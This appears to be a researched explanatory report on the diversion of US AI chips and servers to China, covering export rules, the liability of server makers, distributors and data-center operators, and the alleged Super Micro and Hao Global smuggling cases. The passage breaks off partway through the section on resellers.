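# Complicity of server makers, distributors and data-center operators in AI chip diversion

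## How an AI server reaches its buyer and who vouches for it on the way

AI chip diversion is the movement of advanced AI processors, or servers containing them, to a country, company or use that their export authorisation does not allow. The United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls, and its stated reasons are military. According to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), Chinese forces can use such chips to plan operations, run autonomous military systems and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

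Chips have still reached barred buyers in China. Smugglers with no standing in the trade moved some of them. In other cases, prosecutors and reporters point to insiders, meaning people or firms with a legitimate role in making, selling, shipping, hosting or auditing the servers, whose word or access others rely on. According to a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, seventeen defendants in six separate investigations faced charges by mid-November 2026 over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

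### What the rules restrict

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods with both civilian and military uses, require a licence to send an advanced AI chip, or a server that contains one, to China. For most such chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies a presumption of denial, meaning an applicant should expect a refusal. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 that ship from the United States to a user in China. These chips must have a total processing performance (TPP, the rules' measure of computing power) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that an independent US laboratory will test samples from every shipment and that the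 Chinese recipient screens its own customers.

Stronger chips remain under the presumption of denial, as do sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent that want their servers outside China, for example in Malaysia. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that the licence requirement applies to such companies worldwide, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners wherever the customer operates.

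Until 19 November 2026, a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could buy the strongest chips without a licence. On that date, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, BIS added licence requirements for five countries and for data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese firms. Before then, a server could leave the United States without BIS reviewing the sale first if the papers named a permitted buyer in Kuala Lumpur, so anyone who wanted to divert a server had to get such a buyer named in the papers.

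### One server on its way

In a hypothetical order from the summer of 2025, a young cloud company in Kuala Lumpur buys 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia chips, through a distributor in Singapore.

Nvidia designs the chip, a contract manufacturer called a foundry makes it, and another company may package it. Some foundries and packagers attest to the finished chip's characteristics, as National Law Review (2026) describes, because those characteristics determine which controls apply. A dishonest chip designer could understate them, but there is little to gain from doing so with a genuine Nvidia part, since the industry knows what it can do. Nvidia's serial number on each part and its invoice to the server maker are more useful for tracing the chip.

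The server maker (Super Micro and Dell are two large ones) builds the chips into a complete machine, gives the machine its own serial number and logs which parts went inside. It also keeps the purchase order, which lists the buyer's name, the price and a shipping address. Falsifying the factory log would probably take several people, but one salesperson can falsify the purchase order while entering it, and can also tell the buyer which name and address will raise no questions. The serial number identifies a machine only as long as the label stays on it.

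The distributor, a reseller that the manufacturer has authorised, sits between the server maker and the customer, so the server maker may never speak to the company that will run the machines. The end-user statement is supposed to fill this gap. BIS recommends, but does not require, that sellers collect one for each deal. It should give the customer's address, line of business and role in the transaction, the places of delivery and installation, and the headquarters of the ultimate parent. It should also say whether the customer will use the goods, hold them in stock, resell them to a named party, or rent out computing on them. The customer signs it with a name, title and phone number. The Kuala Lumpur company may be a pass-through company, which falsely declares itself the end user and then sends the goods on to someone else. The distributor can also forge the statement or fill it in on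 the customer's behalf.

When the servers leave the United States, the exporter or its agent makes an electronic filing in the Automated Export System, a government database. In an export, the ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods on its own account, while an intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, only helps to deliver them. A pass-through company is in effect an intermediary listed as the ultimate consignee. If the exporter believes that the sale needs no licence, it enters the symbol NLR, for "no license required". Under BIS's published definition, the exporter is then itself certifying that no licence is needed. The freight forwarder adds an air waybill and a delivery receipt, which show that crates of a certain weight reached a certain warehouse. A dishonest forwarder can relabel the crates there as other goods and send them on to Hong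 Kong under a new waybill.

BIS also suggests a written attestation from the data-center operator that the end user may operate at the site and that the site has the infrastructure for this type of server. AI servers need a lot of power and cooling, so a building without them cannot run the servers, whatever the delivery address. An installation record follows, written by the server maker's staff or the customer's, and careful engineers list the serial numbers by rack. A customer who turns down installation keeps the maker's engineer out of the building, and BIS counts that among its red flags, the signs in a transaction that a seller has to resolve before shipping. Repair requests and audit reports come later. A dishonest operator can falsify the attestation and the installation record, and can skew the audit report by choosing what the auditor sees.

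The buyer's name on the purchase order, end-user statement, export filing and waybill comes from what the customer told the distributor, so a match among the four documents may not independently confirm who the buyer is.

### What the law counts as knowing

Whether a seller has broken the rules often depends on what it knew. The EAR define "knowledge" to include both positive knowledge of a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

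BIS explains how a seller should act under this standard in guidance attached to the regulations. If no red flag appears, the seller can rely on what the customer says and repeat it in the documents it files, with no duty to verify it. Once a red flag appears, the seller has to ask questions and weigh the answers. If the answers do not explain the flag, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS and wait. The flags include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers and a customer offering cash for something that buyers normally finance. The 2025 chip guidance adds flags that fit AI servers better, among them a buyer that had never received such chips before October 2022, a residential address on a large order, and a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power. BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning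 where the goods will go.

For years, enforcement made less use of the broader part of the definition of knowledge than the text allows. That has started to change. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a BIS settlement that depended on what the exporter had reason to know, including awareness of a high probability, and treats it as an escalation. Criminal cases require more because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 punishes wilful violations. Prosecutors have to show what someone actually understood, and private messages tend to matter more for that than a list of red flags.

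Three terms describe how a firm or an employee can be involved in diversion, and the hypothetical Kuala Lumpur order illustrates each. A complicit insider takes part knowingly. In this example, the server maker's account manager knows that the machines will end up in Shenzhen and drafts the end-user statement for the Kuala Lumpur company to sign.

A wilfully blind firm sees warning signs and avoids finding out what they mean. Suppose a distributor notices that its customer is three months old, has given a freight warehouse as the installation address and does not want anyone to come and install the servers. The sales director tells his staff to stop asking questions, and the order ships. The distributor very likely had knowledge under the EAR, even if nobody there ever heard the word "China".

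A firm is deceived if it was itself lied to. For example, a server maker asks for the data center's attestation, checks who owns the company, and sends an engineer, who watches 100 machines start up in their racks. Six weeks later, the customer unplugs the machines and trucks them to the airport. The server maker followed up on what it saw, which was a working data center.

Real cases are harder to sort, partly because one company can contain all three. If the account manager is complicit and hides it from the compliance department, the firm has been deceived in the ordinary sense. It may still be liable, even if its directors did not know, because BIS says an employee's knowledge "can be imputed to a firm". BIS adds that failing to pass such knowledge to senior officials could itself count as self-blinding.

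### Official checks and the seller's own audits

BIS supplements documents with end-use checks, which are official visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used as declared. A pre-license check tests whether the buyer is genuine before goods ship, and a post-shipment verification follows delivery. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how post-shipment verifications work. Specialists pick out high-risk shipments from shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports. An export control officer then visits the end user, accounts for the goods and reports back, and the check receives one of three ratings. "Favorable" means full compliance, and "unfavorable" means signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check,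 for example because the end user would not cooperate, restricted access to the building or could not be found.

From fiscal 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification, or roughly one in 14,600. The total seems to include every export, so coverage of sensitive goods is presumably better. The auditors found 99 of the checks still open in the agency's case system, including 23 that BIS had never carried out. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese party on the internal watch list. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. The lapses show that follow-up was thin, but they are probably weak direct evidence about AI servers, since the 23 missed checks covered goods worth about $1.75 million in all, and these figures would not include a server diverted through Malaysia. A month earlier, Commerce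 Department OIG (2026) had reported similar weaknesses in how BIS chose, documented and acted on checks meant to keep goods out of Russia and Belarus.

US officers have no right of entry abroad, so every check needs the consent of the host government and the company. China withheld consent for more than two years, a BIS official said in January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS responded in 2022 with a stricter policy for companies on its existing Unverified List. The list covers foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm because they could not account for the goods, could not be found, or had a government that blocked the visit, according to the rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Under the new policy, BIS could move a listed company that did not allow a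 check within 60 days to the Entity List, whose members need a licence, usually refused, to receive controlled goods. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year. The inspector general's yearly counts are consistent with this account, with 62 verifications selected in fiscal 2022 and 238 in 2023.

Pressure of this kind gets an officer into the site, but it cannot establish that the servers there are genuine. Singapore, for example, cooperated in June 2025, when its police officers went with BIS agents to inspect the data-center company Megaspeed, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Yet a host warned of a visit can put a dummy server, a non-working replica, in the rack in place of the real one. A refused visit at least leads to an "unverified" rating and some suspicion, whereas a successfully staged visit leads to a favorable rating, which is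 worse than no record because it is misleading.

Sellers also run their own audits. BIS calls it best practice for a supplier to visit the data center, or send an independent certified auditor, to confirm the operator's attestation. But a supplier has even less power than BIS to insist on an inspection. It has only the rights its sales contract grants, and its main threat is to stop selling, which would lose it a customer. The auditor inspects the rooms the operator opens, on a date the operator has agreed to, and checks serial numbers against a list that someone in the supply chain drew up.

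In location verification, servers at known places time a chip's signed replies to estimate how far away it is, without relying on paperwork.

### Why an insider is a different problem

A smuggler outside the supply chain has to get past its records. A trader might buy ten used servers from a bankrupt cloud company and ship them to Hong Kong as office computers. The maker's files would still list the old address, the declared value would be implausible for the weight, and no data center would have signed for the machines. Given time, someone who compared the documents could find the mismatch.

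An insider writes some of the records that an investigator would use to catch him. If the account manager who supplies the customer, the distributor who vouches for the customer and the operator who signs for delivery are working together, their papers will agree, but that agreement is worth no more than one person's assurance. US prosecutors have made roughly this accusation against sales staff of Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced on 19 March 2026 an indictment of three people for allegedly conspiring to divert US-assembled servers to China.

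The red-flag system is especially weak against complicit insiders. The duty to inquire rests on the assumption that the person asking and the person answering have different interests. In practice, a compliance officer who wants to know why a three-month-old company needs 100 servers is likely to ask the salesperson who brought in the order. He knows the customer and has a plausible answer ready, and once she has written it down, the flag counts as resolved.

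## Super Micro: sales staff accused of arranging the diversion

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan accuse two senior salespeople at Super Micro, a server maker in San Jose, California, of using a company abroad that would sign as the end user, telling it what to buy, and helping it answer questions from Super Micro's own compliance staff. The account manager in the hypothetical Kuala Lumpur order does roughly the same. A court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty, another denies the charges and the third is a fugitive. No jury has heard the case yet, so most of the public detail is still the prosecution's version.

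### The defendants and Company-1

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993. When he was arrested in California, he was its senior vice president of business development and a board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in the Taiwan office. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the press release that summarises the indictment, calls him a general manager there, while Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls him "a sales manager in Taiwan". The difference matters somewhat, because the more authority an employee holds, the harder it is for a firm to treat his conduct as his alone.

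The third defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was a contractor whom Super Micro dropped on the day of the announcement. Prosecutors describe him as a broker and "fixer" who worked with Liaw and Chang to get servers to China.

The indictment identifies the buyer only as Company-1, a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors describe as a pass-through company. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, from October 2026, places the company in Thailand and reports that the servers went on to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving them. Those identifications come from the press, and the March indictment charges neither firm. The indictment also refers to Super Micro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Super Micro confirmed that the three men worked for it.

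Each man faced the same three counts in March: conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiracies to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the government, which carry up to five years each. Because the crime in a conspiracy charge is the agreement, prosecutors have to prove what each man knew and agreed to, but do not have to trace every server to China.

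### From the factory to an unmarked box

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang initiated the orders from inside Super Micro. They worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at Company-1 to place purchase orders with Super Micro. The company assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. According to prosecutors, the servers held Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips, all of which needed a licence for export to China, and nobody involved, including Super Micro, had one.

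Most of this journey would have looked ordinary in the shipping records. The first leg ended at the manufacturer's own premises and the second at the customer named on the purchase order. According to the allegations, both deliveries took place, so a receipt signed by Company-1 would have been genuine. The lie was about where the goods went next, which no freight document for the first two legs could have exposed. The plain boxes disguised the goods on the last leg, since a warehouse worker or customs officer would not have seen Super Micro's name on them.

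The order also came from people who knew how the company reviews orders, which helped. A compliance officer normally reads a purchase order as evidence of what the customer wants and checks whether the request makes sense for that customer. Two experienced salespeople can make sure it does, because they know which quantities and explanations won't raise questions.

### Two sums of money

The $2.5 billion that headlines often give as the value of the smuggled servers is approximately what Company-1 spent on Super Micro servers between 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice release. Prosecutors say many of those servers were assembled in the United States. They give a figure for the diversion only for one short period, alleging that at least about $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of Company-1's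 purchases. Much of the rest may also have been diverted, and prosecutors refer to "massive quantities", but the release gives no total.

Super Micro's prices vary, but if an eight-chip server cost around $300,000, $510 million would have bought about 1,700 servers and $2.5 billion would have bought more than 8,000. At roughly ten kilowatts each, 8,000 servers would draw about 80 megawatts before cooling. By these rough guesses, a genuine buyer would have needed a very large data center, or several, to use what Company-1 bought.

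A message that prosecutors attribute to Liaw may explain the burst in the spring of 2025. According to Fortune's March account of the indictment (2026), he wrote to a correspondent about Nvidia chips and urged them to "run fast before May 13". A mid-May deadline would fit the three weeks that prosecutors singled out. But salespeople often hurry orders ahead of deadlines, so the message proves little without evidence that Liaw knew where the machines were going.

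Other messages come closer to that. In March, an executive texted Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and added, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to calm him and kept asking about chip orders. In August 2025, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests for chip smuggling. According to the indictment, Liaw replied with sobbing-face emojis and kept working with Chang and Sun. A defence lawyer could offer an innocent reading of each exchange, since anyone selling Nvidia servers in Asia might have found the arrests alarming. It is harder to see why a company that ran its own servers in its own data center would be "very concerned."

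Prosecutors also say the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers used encrypted applications to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide all this from the compliance team and the US authorities. These messages would be the most damaging evidence if the claim holds up. The release attributes the conversations to the group as a whole, so Liaw's trial will probably centre on which of them he took part in and what he wrote.

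### Getting the orders past the compliance team

Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers to Company-1 internally. Prosecutors say that to get that approval, the defendants and Company-1 executives prepared false records and sent false communications presenting Company-1 as the end user. These records therefore went first to staff inside Super Micro, where two of the people accused of arranging them worked.

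*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that the compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Fortune dates the start of an audit to late 2024. Liaw and Chang then allegedly worked to have the holds removed and to undermine the review. According to the indictment, as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, the defendants used encrypted applications to pass each other draft answers containing false information about Company-1's sales and operations. They also "pressured certain of the U.S. Manufacturer's compliance team members".

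The allegations include both lying to compliance officers and pressing them to release shipments. An officer who receives a well-drafted false answer may honestly believe that she has resolved the red flag, but one who releases a shipment because a co-founder and director is leaning on her may still have her original doubt. If any shipment went out on pressure alone, someone at Super Micro other than the defendants released it with the red flag unresolved, against BIS's guidance. The public summaries do not separate the shipments released because of a lie from any released because of pressure.

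According to the same summary, Chang also helped produce false lease agreements to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center capacity for so many machines. A lease supplied by the customer is weaker evidence than the operator's attestation that BIS recommends, because the landlord may never have seen the lease. Calling the landlord on an independently found number might have shown whether the leases were real.

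Company-1 could have forged a lease without help, but it could hardly have known on its own what worried the compliance team, what answers would satisfy them, or whom to press about a hold. Liaw and Chang were in a position to know all of that. The forgeries only had to answer the team's questions, so they may not have been especially good, and prosecutors do not need to show that the defendants were skilled forgers.

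### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In August 2025, Super Micro carried out an audit that should have checked the paperwork against the servers Company-1 had bought. Prosecutors say those servers had already left for China and that the defendants staged dummy servers in their place at a warehouse Company-1 rented. The U.S. Department of Justice, which published photographs from that warehouse, says the defendants staged thousands of dummies across the inspections of Company-1's storage sites. Prosecutors do not say in the release who built them. Making thousands of replicas that look right on camera takes considerable work, which suggests planning well ahead of the visit.

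The auditor also seems to have been part of the plan. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The replicas would hardly have been needed to deceive a friendly auditor, so they were probably meant mainly for the compliance team, who would read his report and see any photographs in it.

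Super Micro's compliance team ordered an inspection, as BIS recommends. If the allegations are true, the company's sales staff then influenced who carried it out and what he saw.

In December 2025, the US Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification of Company-1's purchases, and the group reused some of the August dummies. Before the inspection, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker took the dummies out of their boxes. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the boxes and the dummies, then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Tom's Hardware writes that the stickers came off the real servers, which is plausible, but prosecutors do not say in their release where the stickers came from.

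Either way, an officer comparing the stickers with a list would have found that they matched, and Super Micro's list could have been accurate. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit.

Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling. Prosecutors published stills with Sun and the other broker circled in white. These may be the most persuasive evidence in the case because they do not depend on anyone's testimony. Prosecutors did not state in the release whose cameras they were or when investigators obtained the footage.

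It is also unclear whether the dummies fooled the officer who carried out the December inspection. Prosecutors write that the men staged them "in an attempt to pass" it. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that the schemes "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". He had an interest in saying so, because Super Micro looks less careless if the dummies also fooled trained federal officers. The grand jury returned the indictment about three months after the inspection, and investigators may already have been suspicious when the officer arrived.

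The setting should have raised questions in any case, because both known stagings took place in warehouses, with the machines in or near their boxes. AI servers lose value quickly, and a company that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them normally wants them running. The servers may have been waiting for a building to be finished, but that explanation fits poorly with leases that supposedly showed enough data-center space. An inspector would have learned more by asking to see some of the servers switched on in a data center than by counting boxes, though the value of that check would still depend on how many machines were picked and who picked them.

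### Pleas and the trial date

Sun and Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 before Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan. Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported Liaw's plea that day, and Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* also reported Sun's plea and Liaw's release on a $5 million bond.

Sun changed his plea to guilty on Thursday 8 October 2026. The four counts he admitted were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the government and obstruct justice. The March indictment had three counts against him, so prosecutors must have added obstruction later. The plea date is inferred from two reports. The Indian Express places the plea on a Thursday and the court filing that disclosed it on the Friday, and Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads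 guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported the plea on Saturday 10 October.

By pleading guilty to conspiracy, Sun admitted agreeing with at least one other person to break the export rules, but his plea does not establish who that was. American courts do not let prosecutors use one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty. Sun could still testify, and a jury could then weigh what he says about Liaw and Chang.

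It is not known whether he will cooperate. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the plea is part of an agreement with prosecutors and that the terms of any cooperation are undisclosed. UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* also reports an agreement, and both give 8 September 2027 as the sentencing date. That is eleven months after the plea and about six months after Liaw's trial should begin. Courts often sentence cooperating witnesses after they testify, so the date is consistent with cooperation, but long gaps can have other causes.

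The judge first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026. At a hearing on 10 June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's response might contain documents useful to the defence. The trial was moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026). In August, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) gave the same month. Tom's Hardware still gave the outdated November date in its October article on Sun.

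Chang has not appeared in court, so he has neither admitted nor answered the charges. Prosecutors listed him as a fugitive in March, and press reports still did in October. The case is incomplete without his answer because several of the most specific allegations about audits and leases concern him.

### Super Micro's account of itself

Super Micro has said since the first day that it is not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its policies and was an effort to get around its controls. On 19 March it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board, and the company made Deanna Luna its acting chief compliance officer. In his letter of 24 March, Liang called Super Micro "a victim of the elaborate schemes orchestrated by these individuals". When Sun pleaded guilty, the company referred reporters to its earlier statements.

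Super Micro's claim that it was the victim of an elaborate scheme depends on the prosecution being broadly right about Liaw, which sets the company against its own co-founder. Super Micro benefits if its internal records show that two salesmen fooled its compliance team, while a defence lawyer may look in them for signs that others knew what Liaw was doing and saw nothing improper in it.

In April, the company announced that its independent directors were investigating. Scott Angel, the lead independent director and a former audit partner at Deloitte, ran the inquiry with Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from the consultancy AlixPartners. The company published the outcome on 20 August 2026, Gerut reported. The investigators found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, that the company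 had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals, or that its past financial statements were unreliable. The company disciplined or dismissed several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

Those findings are narrower than they sound. The reference to "current" senior managers excludes Liaw, who held a senior post until March. The finding that Super Micro did not sell to banned parties is consistent with the indictment, because the alleged buyer was a Southeast Asian company that was not banned, and the alleged offence concerned where the servers went afterwards. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and "a selection of other customers", and the company gave few details of what they had found. It did not mention Liaw by name, the grand jury subpoena or the detention of four of its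 employees for questioning in Taiwan the month before. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here".

Super Micro's dismissals went beyond the two employees in the indictment and included technical support staff, who would normally hear from customers whose servers had broken down or needed setting up. The company gave the reason as failure to follow policy, which could mean anything from helping to conceal a shipment to leaving a form blank. Four days after the announcement, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted two other Super Micro sales managers in connection with servers sold to buyers in China, as Focus Taiwan (2026) reported.

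In 2024, the accounting firm EY resigned in the middle of Super Micro's audit. It wrote that it could no longer rely on what management or the audit committee told it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Indictment of Super Micro Co-Founder Has a Long Backstory* (2026). A board member, Susie Giordano, then led an inquiry that included 11 export transactions. She also found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Prosecutors date the start of the alleged conspiracy to around October 2023, so it would have been under way during her inquiry.

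The company has not published enough to show how much this counts against the review. If none of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, the reviewers missed the customer that mattered. If some did, the false papers passed a second check by people whose job was to be suspicious. Neither possibility suggests bad faith, but both are reasons to give limited weight to the phrase "no evidence" in the 2026 review. A review that works mainly from a company's own files will tend to clear a scheme whose participants wrote those files.

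### What the firm knew, as distinct from its salesmen

Prosecutors have charged three people and describe Super Micro's compliance team as a target of the deception, which counts in the company's favour. According to their release, compliance staff asked questions, held shipments and ordered audits, and their colleagues lied to them. No public document shows that Liang or any other current executive knew that servers were going to China.

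Super Micro's legal exposure does not depend only on Liang. BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, and Liaw was a director and senior vice president. If the jury finds that he knew where the servers were going, BIS could attribute that knowledge to Super Micro. A US company can also be criminally liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if he broke company policy. Jay Clayton, then US attorney in Manhattan, said in the release that the defendants acted "all to drive sales and generate revenues". Prosecutors could use that motive to build a case against the company, but they have not brought one. They have some discretion not to charge a company that had a working compliance programme and cooperated.

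The prosecutors had not finished by the summer. In June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena from the same office for documents about Liaw and the others named in the indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, has also asked Super Micro for documents about its customers, including Company-1. Companies often receive subpoenas as witnesses, so these requests do not settle Super Micro's status, and the August review could not settle it either.

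Wilful blindness is the more difficult issue, and it depends on what other managers saw. Company-1 became one of Super Micro's 15 largest buyers, according to prosecutors' claims reported by Fortune (2026) in May. Executives would have known of a customer that size. They could have welcomed its business without suspecting diversion, since a growing AI cloud company in Southeast Asia was a believable customer in 2024. But the compliance team had doubts serious enough to stop shipments, and an audit was under way by late 2024. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers still reached China the following spring. So for some months Super Micro sold large quantities of restricted equipment to a customer its own compliance team had flagged.

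Whether that was blindness depends on who released the holds and why. If a compliance manager lifted one after reading a false lease and a plausible letter, she would have followed the procedure, and the firm would be close to the deceived server maker that watches 100 machines start up and later loses track of them. If a manager above her cleared the shipment because Liaw wanted it and the revenue was large, the firm would be much harder to defend, because awareness of a high probability of diversion is enough under the export rules. Both could have happened on different days. The team's holds help the company show that it had controls, but they are also the best evidence that someone there had noticed a problem.

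Liaw's history raises questions about Super Micro's decision to bring him back, though it is not evidence of what he did later. He left the company and its board at the time of an SEC accounting investigation, which Super Micro settled in 2020 for $17.5 million. The SEC separately charged a former finance chief. Liaw returned in May 2021 as an outside consultant, became a senior vice president and rejoined the board in December 2023, two months after the alleged conspiracy began. In August 2024 the short seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when a company's shares fall, criticised his rehiring. Super Micro has disclosed that subpoenas followed the report. The board therefore knew that outsiders were worried about Liaw's return, but criticism of his rehiring was not a warning that servers were being diverted.

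Super Micro itself pleaded guilty in 2006 to a federal felony over sales of computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine. The conviction is twenty years old and is poor evidence of what anyone knew in 2025. But it does show that the company had dealt with export enforcement before, and that federal prosecutors have been willing to charge Super Micro itself when they thought the facts supported it.

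Shareholders have gone further than prosecutors. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a federal court in California six days after the indictment became public, accuses the company and senior executives of misleading investors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supermicro Investor Sues Over Affiliates’ AI Smuggling Charges* (2026), it alleges that Super Micro hid both its weak export controls and the significant amount of its sales that went to companies based in China. The complaint draws on the Justice Department's announcement, so it adds little independent evidence about who knew what, and no court has tested its claims yet.

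The answer is probably in internal records of who placed and lifted each hold on Company-1's orders, the reason given for lifting it, and which executives received a copy. The grand jury subpoena may produce some of these records. Liaw's lawyer expects that the company's files could help his client. If he uses them at trial in March 2027, they may show how far up the company the compliance team's doubts reached.

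## Resellers in Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles, and the suppliers that sold to them

Super Micro's compliance staff could question Company-1, which bought directly from Super Micro. A seller has less information when its customer is another American company that plans to resell the hardware. If the seller delivers inside the United States, it makes no export filing, and it may know the final buyer only as a name the customer wrote on a form. Federal prosecutors have brought cases against three such resellers, in Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles. The Houston reseller has admitted smuggling. Most public information about the other two comes from accusations in indictments.

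### Hao Global and its orders from Lenovo

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, founded Hao Global LLC in November 2014. Covering Katy, a local news outlet, reports that the company was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began using it to buy AI chips, operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. According to his plea agreement, he agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips for about $160 million, roughly $23,000 each.

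The Wire China reported in March 2026 that the seller was Lenovo, a computer maker headquartered in Beijing and North Carolina, and found nothing in the court documents to suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) identifies the supplier only as "U.S. Global Technology Company". Tyler Fox, a Commerce Department agent, swore the complaint against Benlin Yuan, who allegedly joined the same network later.

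The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips and still has to be built into a server. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November an international logistics firm collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Because the firm handled both the pickup and the export, it had a better chance than Lenovo of noticing that an American customer's equipment was leaving the country. It is not known whether anyone at the firm noticed.

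Hsu's second order was about five times as large. The real customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that The Wire China links to Shengda, a data-center logistics firm in Shenzhen. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million, this time declaring an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards for collection in February. BIS agents detained those boards when Hsu tried to export them through Atlanta.

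Hao Global kept collecting chips from its supplier. According to Fox, it booked another pickup at the distribution center on 14 March, and the goods reached a New York warehouse the next day. It is unclear whether anyone had told Lenovo about Atlanta. BIS may have kept quiet to protect its investigation, in which case Lenovo had no new reason to stop, but if Lenovo did know, the March pickup is hard to explain.

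The $160 million in the headlines is the value of what Hsu exported or tried to export. Fox puts Hao Global's purchases at $60 million or more, and Covering Katy reports payments of $53 million, so well under half of the planned chips seem to have been sold.

### False labels and a $1 million payment

After Atlanta, Hsu sent his chips through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small technology company, had workers there cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. The export filings described the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". The logistics company that ran the warehouse knew little about its cargo, because the orders it received typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions.

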